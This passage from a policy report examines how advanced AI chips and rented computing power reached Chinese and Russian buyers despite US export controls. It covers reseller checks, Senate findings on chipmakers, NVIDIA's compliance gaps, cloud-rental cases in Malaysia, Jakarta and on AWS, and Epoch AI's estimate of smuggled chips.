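For AI chips, BIS's May 2025 guidance suggests asking a reseller for the name and address of its next customer, and for the end user if the reseller knows who that is. It also suggests having the reseller promise to pass the US requirements on to its own customers. In practice, the seller checks one step past its buyer and relies on promises after that. If Quillon sold to a second distributor, the server maker might learn only that distributor's name and never hear of Osier Labs, which was going to run the servers. If any distributor fails to pass on the requirements, the buyers below it have no contractual duty to follow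 them.

How much more checking a seller can reasonably do depends partly on price. A hundred eight-chip servers cost about $30 million to $50 million. If sending someone to inspect their destination cost $10,000, the visit would add at most about 0.03% to the price. For an order of 10,000 simple chips at $5 each, the same visit would cost a fifth of the order's value. A maker of cheap chips cannot afford to investigate each sale, so it has to audit how its distributors screen their customers.

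### Four chipmakers and Russian weapons

In September 2023, the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations began an inquiry into cheap chips, after investigators kept finding American components in Russian weapons in Ukraine. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the subcommittee's majority staff, examined Analog Devices, AMD, Intel and Texas Instruments. The staff asked the companies for their compliance procedures, their responses to reports of their parts in weapons, and data on exports since 2021 to Russia and ten other places, including China, Turkey and Kazakhstan.

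Army Technology's *US investigates domestic components in Russian weapons* gives the figures behind the choice of the four companies, which had made more than 40% of nearly 2,500 components analysed. About 16% came from Analog Devices and 15% from Texas Instruments. These figures show whose chips Russia used, but they don't establish poor screening, because a chip in a missile fired in 2024 may have left its maker years before the invasion, when the sale was legal. The staff also found that the companies' 2023 exports to several countries linked to diversion were well above pre-war levels. That is more suggestive of poor screening, though ordinary demand could account for some of the increase.

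The finding about audits is firmer, because the companies' own records could confirm or refute it. None of the four companies audited every distributor's export controls each year. The staff also judged that none did enough internal auditing, and that all except AMD had been slow to respond when outside investigators traced parts to them. Since the start of 2024 each company had blocked sales to organisations possibly involved in supplying Russia, but the staff thought the companies could have done so sooner. The staff recommended yearly audits of every distributor and asked chipmakers to send their compliance plans to BIS for comment.

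The staff wrote that some of the companies had done the "bare minimum required by law", which suggests that the law requires too little. If a company can meet its obligations without regularly checking the distributors that handle its chips, tougher enforcement of the existing rules will have limited effect.

Richard Blumenthal, the panel's chairman, went further at the hearing, blaming the "knowing neglect or willful ignorance of American companies", according to Rev's transcript, *Homeland Security Committee Hearing on US Tech and Russia*. Under the export rules, wilful ignorance can amount to knowledge, while neglect generally cannot. Missing audits are good evidence of neglect, but to show wilful ignorance Blumenthal would need something like an email showing that a manager suspected a distributor and decided not to investigate.

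Analog Devices promised to audit its distributors' export controls every year and to commission an outside assessment of its own programme, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Calls for Chipmakers to Boost Export Compliance, Scrutinize Distributors* (2024). Blumenthal called this a step in the right direction but not enough. Army Technology reported that the company said it was impossible to stop diversion completely. That is surely true of parts that cost a few dollars and are resold many times, but the staff's recommendation was more modest than stopping all diversion. An audit can find a distributor that never screens anyone, even if it misses one that keeps convincing false records.

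### What Chinese military buyers were asking for

Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, studied the chain from the buyers' end, using more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records. The analysis was done for WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. The records still mentioned restricted NVIDIA chips, including the A100 and H100, after successive rounds of US controls. Many notices named the chips openly on official military procurement sites.

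The study uses these records to trace a network of 374 companies and organisations. The network includes military units, defence universities and state-owned companies as well as shell companies and commercial middlemen, so the figure is not a count of smugglers. Costello found that military buyers relied increasingly on intermediaries and on rented computing power. In some records, American chips were hidden inside server systems described as domestic Chinese products, so a supplier searching the notices for NVIDIA's name would have missed them.

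Procurement records have the advantage that buyers wrote them for their own purposes, not for American investigators. But a notice asking for eight H100 chips shows only that someone wanted them, and even a signed contract doesn't prove delivery. A single purchase can also produce several records, such as a tender, a correction and an award, so the 3,800 records may represent fewer purchases. Contracts don't usually show whether the chips left their maker before the controls began, a problem C4ADS also had with its much smaller set of contracts. WireScreen also has a commercial interest in persuading companies that they need to know more about Chinese buyers.

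Even so, the study is good evidence that military demand continued and that the buyers expected someone to meet it. It also suggests a check that few sellers seem to make, which is to have a Chinese speaker search for contract awards before the sale. If a distributor's customer has won a contract to supply AI servers to a Chinese military unit, the award may be public even if the customer is not on the Entity List.

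### Why a seller might prefer not to ask

A company that sells a server receives the same payment whether the machine stays in Malaysia or goes on to China. Asking questions takes time and may lose the sale to a competitor. It can also create legal trouble, because a seller that discovers a suspicious fact has to act on it, while a seller that never learned of it can plead ignorance. Critics of the chip companies argue that this gives sellers a reason not to find out.

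In *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, an opinion article in Fortune, Caro (2026) says that NVIDIA grew by selling to everyone without needing to know where its chips ended up. In fiscal 2025 NVIDIA billed customers in Singapore for $23.7 billion, 18% of its revenue, but shipments to Singapore were less than 2% of revenue. At least $21 billion worth of products went elsewhere. NVIDIA explained that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices, so the gap is not evidence of smuggling. However, the company's public accounts classified sales by billing location, so outsiders could learn little from them about where the chips were.

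The incentive is clearer for individual salespeople. Employees involved in the sales to CSCC earned commissions for meeting quotas, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. They would have received that money within months, whereas Cadence's penalty came ten years after the first illegal sale. The $140 million penalty may not have been large enough to deter even the company. If all $45.3 million had been profit, the expected penalty would have exceeded it only if the chance of being caught was above about one in three. If half had been profit, the threshold would have been about one in six. This calculation ignores damage to the company's reputation and the risk of prison for its staff, both of which may deter people more than the fine.

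Chip companies reply that they cannot follow every machine. In May 2025 Jensen Huang said that buyers monitored themselves carefully, and noted that one of NVIDIA's large AI systems weighs nearly two tonnes. Weight is a poor argument, because freight companies move heavier things every day. Caro reports that on 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee he believed computers containing NVIDIA's chips were being smuggled, and described the supply chain as "complicated and vast". The supply chain's complexity is a more convincing defence for a company several sales away from the buyer. But EconoTimes' *Nvidia's compliance changes came too late, interview guest says* (2026) quotes a compliance specialist who said that companies can check customers and end users even when the supply chain is hard to trace.

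The shortage of AI chips also weakens the critics' case. When a manufacturer can sell everything it makes, turning away a doubtful buyer costs it little, because another customer will take the machines. A distributor or salesman has more to lose. The manufacturer may sell the same number of servers either way, but a salesman who loses a large order loses the commission, and the next buyer may belong to a colleague. A company that wants honest answers from its sales staff could withhold commission until someone has confirmed where the servers are running, or take it back if the servers went to a forbidden buyer.

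### NVIDIA's own checks

By October 2026, US officials had reportedly found gaps in NVIDIA's due diligence on its customers. In her June letter, which the Senate Banking Committee published, Senator Warren had already asked whether the board's audit committee had reviewed customer checks after the Supermicro indictment or brought in outside auditors. She also noted that NVIDIA still listed Supermicro as a partner.

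In early December four members of Congress questioned Huang and then NVIDIA's general counsel, Tim Teter, behind closed doors. According to *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026), Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had named Teter as the person in charge of export compliance, but Teter had said it wasn't really him. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, said NVIDIA's controls were probably those of a company that made chips for video games.

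These are politicians' summaries of long private interviews, and "in charge" can mean several things in a large company, but members of both parties formed a similar impression. If they are right, NVIDIA had a legal problem as well as an organisational one, because BIS expects a responsible senior official to assess what employees learn about a deal. Without one, a salesperson's doubts may lead to no action, as the credit manager's did at Cadence. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026) reported that Teter has said NVIDIA's review of Megaspeed raised no red flags, although Megaspeed had no revenue and its ownership was unclear.

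NVIDIA is now hiring its first chief compliance officer, who will report to the board as well as to Huang, according to EconoTimes.

By August 2026 NVIDIA also reportedly had a list of approved buyers. In principle, this is a stronger control than a "no sell" list like the one on which NVIDIA placed Megaspeed. With a "no sell" list, sellers can supply any company that isn't on it, so a blocked buyer can come back under a new name. With an approved list, the newly named company has to pass a review first. The benefit depends on whether server makers and distributors, which make many of the sales to final buyers, also have to follow the list, and on the quality of the review. If a review found no red flags in a company with no revenue and unclear owners, NVIDIA could approve another buyer like Megaspeed, and distributors would then have NVIDIA's assurance that it was safe to supply.

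## Shipping chips and renting them out: access through cloud companies and resellers

A company that passes NVIDIA's review may be buying chips only to rent them out. Until November 2026, US law mostly let such compute providers rent to Chinese customers that would have needed a licence to take delivery of the same machines. Press reports about these rentals often don't make clear whether the provider was deceived about who the user was, or knew and broke no rule.

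### Holding a chip and using one

A laboratory that buys a hundred servers can keep them for years, move them or sell them. If it rents them instead, the operator keeps the servers and can end the arrangement. The laboratory has less control, but it can still train a model on its own data and may end up with much the same result.

Under the export rules, from November 2023 a Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence to take delivery of a restricted server, but not to rent the same server from a Malaysian operator. BIS's guidance of May 2026 confirmed the licence requirement but still did not require data centres to stop using the chips, according to The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026).

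### Why renting was not an export

In October 2008 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) how export law applied to cloud computing. BIS replied in January 2009 with an advisory opinion, a letter that applies the rules to the facts the asker has described. BIS reasoned that selling computing capacity is not subject to the export rules because the provider does not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the customer. The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. If a foreign customer took its results abroad, the provider was not the exporter of those results either, because the customer got the main benefit.

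The opinion had limits. A provider that sent the customer controlled software or non-public technical manuals would be exporting them. Americans also needed a licence for any service that they knew would directly help with missiles in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere. But a provider with no duty to ask about its customers was unlikely to know that its service would help in these ways.

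Some of the reasoning suited the clouds of 2008 better than today's AI data centres. The company had told BIS that it could not see what program a customer was running, and that the work moved among so many machines that nobody could say which one a customer was using. BIS relied on the second claim when it decided that an older restriction, which barred nationals of five countries from using certain exported computers, did not apply to such clouds. That claim would not hold for a Chinese company that leases 300 particular servers for several months. But BIS's main conclusion did not depend on it, and nothing is shipped to the user of an AI data centre either.

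BIS used the same reasoning in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which the lawyer DeButts (2014) counts as its third opinion on cloud services. This opinion concerned customers abroad who use software on an American server without downloading it. BIS answered that no software is exported, even if the user is a foreign government, because these customers send in data and get processed data back. It acknowledged that technology might still be exported.

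*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, states that US export controls did not stop data centres from giving customers remote access to AI chips, even when the customers were in places where shipping the chips would have needed a licence.

Even so, renting was sometimes unlawful. In a policy statement of 13 May 2025, BIS (2025) updated its earlier opinions and warned that training AI models could assist military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded* lists the activities that might need a licence, including shipping chips to a foreign compute provider while knowing that it will train models for companies headquartered in China. But the licence requirement depended on knowing of a military-intelligence or weapons use, so a provider could still train a model for a Chinese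 bank.

### Chinese universities and American clouds

*Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*, an August 2024 Reuters report carried by VOA, draws on more than 50 Chinese tender documents. At least 11 state-linked organisations had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Four of them named Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and went through Chinese intermediaries.

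Reuters' companion piece, *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud*, lists seven of the 11 entities as seeking computing on NVIDIA chips and three as seeking AI models made by Anthropic or OpenAI. The other, Zhejiang Lab, wanted AWS computing power for its own model but later said it had not gone through with the purchase. Tenders show what entities hope to buy, so the actual number of users may be lower.

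Payments to AWS resellers for access to chips were small. The Southern University of Science and Technology paid a different intermediary 196,000 yuan for four months on one server with eight A100 chips, or a little over 8 yuan (about $1.20) per chip per hour. At that price, the 200,000 yuan that Shenzhen University spent on an AWS account would have rented one such server for about four months. A vocational college in Fujian paid 85,000 yuan for an account that was supposed to give access to clusters of more than 4,000 A100s, enough to rent 4,000 of them for two and a half hours at the same rate. AWS said that most of the college's tender was for skills training and that the cloud part used no restricted chips, which is easy to believe given the price.

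An institute of the University of Science and Technology of China issued a much larger tender, for 500 servers with eight A100s each. At the same price, they would cost about $3.4 million a month. A company in Hefei won the contract, but the documents do not name the cloud provider, which may not have been American. The servers could even have been in China, where companies could lawfully buy A100s until 2022. BIS put the university on the Entity List in May 2024, two months after the tender. The listing restricted what suppliers could send to the university, but did not by itself stop anyone from renting computing power to it.

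In the AWS cases, AWS's customer was presumably the reseller, and the users were university staff. For Shenzhen University, the reseller was Yunda Technology. It is unclear whose name was on the account or whether AWS asked who the users were, which the law did not require. AWS said it complied with all applicable laws, and nothing in the tenders contradicts that. Amazon knew it had Chinese customers, since two former executives told Reuters that it had sales teams dedicated to them, but it might not have known which university a particular reseller was buying for.

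The best evidence that a buyer got round a provider's own rules is that a state-backed Chinese centre for chip-design software spent 600,000 yuan on an overseas AWS account to use Anthropic's Claude 3 model. Anthropic did not allow customers in China to use Claude, and AWS customers had to accept Anthropic's terms. If the centre used the account as planned, it broke those terms, though not US export law.

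### Hard drives in Malaysia

*Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, a Wall Street Journal report by Huang and Lin (2025), describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of data for training an AI model. The engineers' employer, which the report does not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced NVIDIA chips at a Malaysian data centre. The engineers later returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

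Carrying the data in suitcases was convenient but not necessary. The engineers thought that sending so much data over the internet could take months, which would be true at about 100 megabits per second. A connection ten times faster would have taken about a week, so searching luggage would not have stopped a customer with a faster connection.

Renting also cost the company far less up front. Buying 300 servers at $300,000 to $500,000 each would cost $90 million to $150 million. Renting them for a month would cost about $3.5 million, assuming eight chips per server and $2 per chip per hour.

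The company had first used the data centre in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Later that year, NVIDIA and its vendors began auditing end users more strictly. The data centre then asked its Chinese client to work through a Malaysian company instead, which both thought might attract less scrutiny. The client registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent.

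On paper, the provider's customer was Malaysian, but the user was a Chinese AI developer. The provider knew this because it had suggested the arrangement. The new company may have misled auditors working for NVIDIA or a server maker if they checked only the directors' names. An auditor who asked who owned the holding company would have been more likely to discover the Chinese developer.

The rental itself probably needed no licence, since the engineers travelled two months before BIS's May 2025 statement and Huang and Lin report no military purpose. Lying to a supplier to obtain the servers could have been an offence, as the fraud charges in Singapore show, but nobody has publicly accused this data centre of doing so. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken the law. According to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), the ministry added that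 servers with NVIDIA chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law and that data centres were free to make their own commercial decisions. It also said that circumventing export controls was illegal, which leaves open whether it considered such a rental circumvention.

Huang and Lin mention a second Malaysian deal that is harder for a supplier to guard against. A data centre had earmarked 200 AI servers for an American cloud company, but a Beijing technology firm took over the lease. A server maker that asked about the intended tenant before delivery could have received a truthful and reassuring answer.

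### INF Tech in Jakarta

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, used about 2,300 NVIDIA Blackwell chips in Indonesia without any known concealment. *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, a Tom's Hardware article that retells a November 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation, traces the chips from NVIDIA to the server maker Aivres and then to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company. Indosat bought 32 racks of 72 chips each for about $100 million and had them in place in Jakarta by October 2025.

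Aivres, which also supplied Megaspeed, reportedly found INF Tech as a client before Indosat bought the racks. Representatives of Fudan University, where INF's founder Qi Yuan heads the AI institute, reportedly joined the negotiations, though only INF signed the contract. Indosat therefore knew its customer's name and nationality before the purchase, as did Aivres if the report is right.

PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* reports that Inspur, the listed Chinese server maker, owns one-third of Aivres's parent company. If that is correct, even BIS's suspended 50% affiliates rule would not have covered Aivres through this stake alone. The article also reports that the servers ended up in China, which seems to be a mistake, because shipping them there would have needed a licence and export lawyers told the Wall Street Journal that the deal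 complied with the rules.

NVIDIA said that its compliance team evaluates and clears partners before they receive its products. That review would cover Aivres, and perhaps Indosat, but NVIDIA's statement does not show that it evaluated INF. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said that every foreign customer, whether American or Chinese, is subject to the same regulations. INF said it does no research with military applications and complies with US export controls.

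INF's statement about its research matters most under the law of the time. Fudzilla's *China taps Nvidia kit through a maze of middlemen* dates the sale to mid-2024, so BIS's May 2025 statement came between the sale and the installation. The deal might have needed a licence if Aivres or Indosat had known that INF would train models for Chinese military intelligence. No public evidence suggests that INF would do so. Critics answer that Beijing can compel any Chinese company to cooperate with the state. That is an argument for a stricter law, because the general possibility of compulsion falls well short of knowledge about a particular model.

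Much larger companies rent abroad too. Benzinga (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that Tencent, one of China's biggest technology companies, was using Blackwell chips owned by the Japanese company Datasection near Osaka.

### Deceived providers and informed ones

Better identity checks could help a provider that has been deceived about its user, but they are no use to one that already knows its user and is free to serve them. The reported cases involve much less deception of providers than the word "loophole" might suggest.

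| Case | Provider's customer on paper | User | What the provider knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University and AWS | Probably Yunda Technology, a reseller | The university | Not publicly known |
| 500-server tender | A company in Hefei | An institute of the University of Science and Technology of China | Not publicly known, and neither is the provider |
| Malaysian hard drives | A new company in Kuala Lumpur | An unnamed Chinese AI developer | Who the user was |
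| Jakarta | INF Tech | INF Tech | Who the user was |

Only the first two cases could involve a deceived provider, and nobody has shown that they do. Even if AWS wrongly believed that Yunda was buying for itself, serving the real user would not have been illegal. A case counts as a screening failure only if serving the real user legally required a licence, and the public evidence does not clearly show this for any of the four.

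The distinction also matters for Megaspeed, which The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* describes as a data-centre company. Chinese tenants could have lawfully used chips that stayed in its data centres, but not any chips it sent on to China without a licence. A report that Chinese companies "got" chips through a provider may mean that they rented access to the chips or that the chips were shipped to them.

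### What a compute provider can see

A compute provider has a continuing relationship with the user, or at least with whoever pays, while a server maker learns little about a machine after delivery. Heim and Egan (2023) compared the two positions for BIS in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*. They argued that providers can keep verifying who a customer is, measure how much computing it uses and restrict or end its access at any time. Export controls on chips don't provide these abilities once the chips have been sold.

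Much of the information comes from ordinary billing. The provider knows how many chips a customer had and for how long, and can use that to estimate the size of a training run. Indosat, for example, could make this estimate for INF's 2,304 chips without seeing INF's code. Each chip can perform about 2.5 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. Over 90 days, the total would be about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, close to outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

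How a customer uses chips gives a provider some evidence of what they are for. Training a large model tends to keep many chips busy together for weeks, whereas demand on a service that answers users' questions rises and falls during the day. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concluded that providers could probably distinguish such workloads using basic technical data they already have, but that the methods still need work to withstand customers who try to disguise what they are doing. A provider also cannot tell what data a customer is training on without access to the customer's code and data, so it might recognise a large training run without knowing whether the model is for a hospital or an army.

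Log-in locations can help a provider work out who a customer is. If a supposedly Malaysian customer's engineers always connect from Beijing, the provider has a reason to ask who owns the customer. But customers can route their connections through another country. In the hard-drive case, the engineers traveled to Malaysia, so their network addresses might have looked local, though the staff who let them in would have known the engineers were not.

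A provider's biggest advantage over a seller is that it can cut off a customer, and this matters most early on. A provider that discovers a forbidden user in the first week of a three-month run can prevent most of the work. If it finds out after the run, the customer may already have taken the model, which can be easy to move. The results from Malaysia, for example, would have fitted on one ordinary hard drive.

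### What resellers and whole-machine leases hide

These advantages depend on how the provider rents out its machines. Suppose a reseller rents 40 servers and sublets them to 40 clients, one of which is a laboratory on the Entity List. The provider may see one account, one monthly payment and the combined use of 40 servers. The reseller knows the laboratory's name, but the provider can learn it only if the reseller shares it or the provider controls the log-ins closely enough to tell the clients apart.

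A large user can also look small by renting through several resellers. If the laboratory rents ten servers through each of five resellers, none of them sees a customer with more than ten. The provider sees all 50 but has no obvious reason to add them together. Chinese public tenders sometimes reveal the link between a user and its reseller, as they did for Shenzhen University and Yunda, but a private company need not publish a tender.

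Under a bare-metal lease, the customer gets whole machines and installs its own software, so it normally creates its own user accounts too. The provider knows who the leaseholder is and can measure electricity and network traffic, but it may have no record of who logs in. The leaseholder could sublet half the machines without changing the provider's invoice.

| Company | Whose name it ordinarily has | What it sees of the use | Can it stop the work? |
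|---|---|---|---|
| Server maker | The buyer | Almost nothing after delivery | No |
| Cloud provider that manages the machines | The account holder | Chips, hours and log-ins | Yes, by closing the account |
| Provider with a bare-metal lease | The leaseholder | Machines, power and network traffic | Yes, by disconnecting them |
| Reseller | Its own clients | Each client's orders and often its usage | Usually, for its own clients |
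| Data-centre landlord | The tenant | Power, deliveries and removals | Yes, if the lease allows it |

Some businesses split these roles further. Huang and Lin describe a fund that raised money from investors, found customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, and bought hundreds of NVIDIA servers to install in a Malaysian data centre. The fund's manager would have the contracts with the users, while the data centre's operator would see the power use and the people entering the building. Someone would have to combine the two sets of records to find out whether a customer was using its servers or had passed them on.

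## The recurring failures, and how much got through

Eight kinds of failure account for nearly all the cases so far. Many entries below depend on allegations that no court has tested, and some cases belong in several rows.

| Failure | What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the name and not the beneficiary | The seller screened the company on the order but not whoever stood behind it | Sophgo, Megaspeed, Cadence |
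| Trusting the customer's papers | The seller accepted a statement without comparing it with an independent record | Sophgo, Supermicro, Cadence, the Singapore fraud case |
| Stopping at the first buyer | The seller did not find out whom its buyer would supply | American chips in Russian weapons, possibly AWS's resellers |
| Checking once | The seller approved a customer and did not look properly again until much later | Supermicro, Cadence |
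| Overlooking an order that does not fit | The size or type of the order made little sense for that customer | Sophgo, Supermicro, Megaspeed |
| Insiders or incentives against asking | People at the seller gained from the sale and hid or ignored what they knew | Supermicro, Janford, Cadence, the Malaysian hard drives |
| No legal duty to ask | The law let the provider serve the customer whoever the user was | INF Tech in Jakarta, the Malaysian hard drives, Chinese universities' cloud accounts |
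| An authority that did not act | Officials had a warning but left the buyer free to go on buying | Megaspeed |

Supermicro and Cadence each appear in four rows, so fixing any one failure would probably not have stopped either scheme. For example, a stricter end-use form would not help much if a senior executive helps the customer fill it in.

Accepting an order that doesn't fit the customer is the easiest failure to avoid, because the seller already has the order. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes US prosecutors as saying that Company-1 "did not have the capacity to store or use" the servers it was buying from Supermicro.

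Finding the beneficiary takes more work. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* cites a lawyer in Southeast Asia who said Chinese companies could get restricted chips fairly easily by setting up local subsidiaries. Such a subsidiary needs a licence, so this works only if the supplier misses or ignores the parent company.

False papers can support very large orders. In the March 2026 case against a man from Hong Kong and two Americans, the defendants allegedly signed false certifications for 750 servers worth about $170 million, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*.

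Even a visit may not help if the inspector isn't checking whether the buyer is allowed to have the equipment. Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases includes a $120 million order that a broker calling himself William arranged for a Chinese appliance company. The order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by NVIDIA, whose staff wanted to make sure the equipment was properly installed.

Insiders may be a problem at NVIDIA as well as at server makers. According to EconoTimes, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people in August 2026 and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with NVIDIA's B300 chips had entered China. The accused reportedly included NVIDIA employees (Dent, 2026, *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*).

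### Warnings that officials did not act on

Megaspeed is the only case in the table's last row, but there may be many others. Dozens of Commerce Department investigations into the diversion of NVIDIA chips reportedly stalled, leading frustrated investigators to begin sending cases to the FBI. These allegations come from a CBS News report based on four anonymous sources, as summarised in International Business Times' *Commerce Investigators Sent Nvidia Cases to FBI After Being Thwarted Within Department* (2026). A spokesman for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them "completely false".

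In a joint statement in November, the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice counted 17 defendants charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. This is consistent with the CBS report, since a department can bring six cases and still drop dozens. Investigators also have good reasons to drop weak cases, so the reasons these cases stalled matter more than their number.

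YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) reports that in 2025 Commerce investigators received an instruction to clear all contact with NVIDIA through Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and a separate order not to name Megaspeed in external communications. The department has not said who gave the instruction or whether either order slowed the case. If the order not to name Megaspeed covered conversations with suppliers, agents could not have warned server makers and distributors about the company.

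Trade records cited by YAC News show that Megaspeed bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing NVIDIA technology between June 2024 and February 2026. Any equipment it bought after NVIDIA blocked the company in June 2025 must have come from other suppliers or from orders already in progress.

In a November letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators cited reports that officials in the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department had known of concerns about Megaspeed but had not acted to block its supply. The senators asked all three to preserve their records, which may eventually show what each official knew.

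### How the cases came to light

| Case | How it came to light | What the seller's own checks contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Sophgo | TechInsights took a Huawei processor apart | TSMC reportedly refused a later, suspicious order |
| Supermicro | Criminal charges; BIS had earlier held shipments to Company-1 | An audit in August 2025, after the alleged shipments |
| Megaspeed | Commerce Department monitoring, then press reports | Supermicro blocked it by name; NVIDIA followed after Commerce asked for records |
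| Singapore fraud case | An anonymous tip | The suppliers' questions produced the allegedly false answers |
| Cadence | The company's American legal team reviewed the account | The review stopped the sales, five years after the university's listing |
| Janford, Hao Global, Earthmade | Criminal charges | None publicly known |
| Rented computing power | Journalists read tenders and interviewed people involved | The law required no check on who the user was |
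| Chips in Russian weapons | Investigators took weapons apart | Three of the four makers were slow to respond, according to Senate staff |

Cadence is the only clear case in which the seller's own review uncovered the hidden customer, and a change in the law had prompted that review. TSMC may also have recognised a Huawei design without help. In most other cases, people who had no part in the sale discovered the hidden customer.

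Some of these people work from public records. For an investigation with The New York Times, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 Chinese procurement documents, looking for restricted chips and the servers that would contain them. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source investigation group, used export data to find six shipments of A100 and H100 chips, worth $642,060 in all, to two Chinese companies. Short sellers look for such evidence too. In the Megaspeed case, Culper Research published its allegations in May 2026, but the Commerce Department had already been investigating since 2024.

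The public seldom hears about screening that works, so the known failures don't show that screening rarely works. An ordinary refusal leads to no indictment or teardown, and the seller has little reason to announce it. Supermicro's refusal to deal with Megaspeed is known mainly because prosecutors quoted messages about getting around it, and TSMC's decision to drop PowerAIR became public through a newspaper.

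### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100, measured in 8-bit operations per second, so a faster chip counts as more than one. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power and 3% of the world's. At the upper end of the range, smuggled chips would make up more than half of China's total.

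The estimate combines two models. One starts with chips leaving the legal supply chain. Epoch AI listed the public smuggling allegations from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed, and arrived at about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling.

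A rough version of the calculation shows how much depends on that last step. For Supermicro, Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips, but NVIDIA catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites, and Epoch AI assumed that between none and all of the missing 50,000 reached China. Taking the middle of both ranges and adding the smaller cases gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also assumed that reports are about 80% accurate, which lowers the figure to about 150,000. If investigators and journalists have detected a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is about 600,000. The full model, which repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain input, has a median of 530,000.

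The other model starts with the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers can advertise. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. Epoch AI assumed that 38 to 150 dealers were active that year, with most selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips each. The midpoints of these ranges, on a logarithmic scale, are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips a year. The model then adds chips that never pass through a dealer and allows for much larger sales between April and July 2025, when the United States had stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that NVIDIA made for China. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of chips in those months. This model's median for both years is 700,000 chips.

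Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two models, giving more weight to the first. The combined median is closer to the higher of the two models' medians because both distributions have a long tail of very large values. The medians are 159,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 480,000 for 2025. The number of chips rose less steeply, from 169,000 to 280,000, because smugglers were moving more powerful ones.

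#### Where the estimate is weak

The biggest problem is the detection rate, which nobody has measured for chips. Epoch AI's central value of about 25% draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than many illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but the rate could still be very different. In the rough calculation, a rate of 10% gives 1.5 million H100-equivalents and 80% gives about 190,000. Epoch AI's text puts the upper end of its range at 80%, but a footnote puts it at 60%.

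The estimate also depends heavily on Supermicro and Megaspeed, which account for about nine-tenths of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the list of allegations. If the only Supermicro servers to reach China were the $510 million worth that prosecutors quantified, and Megaspeed diverted nothing, the rough calculation would give fewer than 200,000. But prosecutors allege that most of Company-1's purchases went to China. According to International Business Times, Reuters has since reported that Megaspeed had contracts with NVIDIA worth more than $13 billion. Not everything under contract was necessarily delivered, but the import figure that Epoch AI used may be too low.

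Combining two models narrows the range, but the narrower range is justified only to the extent that the models' errors are independent. Epoch AI's models overlap because both use the same five smaller cases as evidence and both rely on press reports.

Comparing the result with other estimates is a weak test for a similar reason. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to reach a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI based much of its model of the Chinese market on the CNAS study, so the three estimates were likely to be similar.

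Finally, the estimate covers only chips and servers that physically entered China, so it excludes computing power that Chinese companies rented abroad. Its list of cases also omits TSMC's production of dies for Sophgo, the largest known failure at a foundry. Those dies presumably count as part of China's domestic production once Huawei has built them into processors, so even a perfect estimate of smuggling would miss them.

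### What the trade records show

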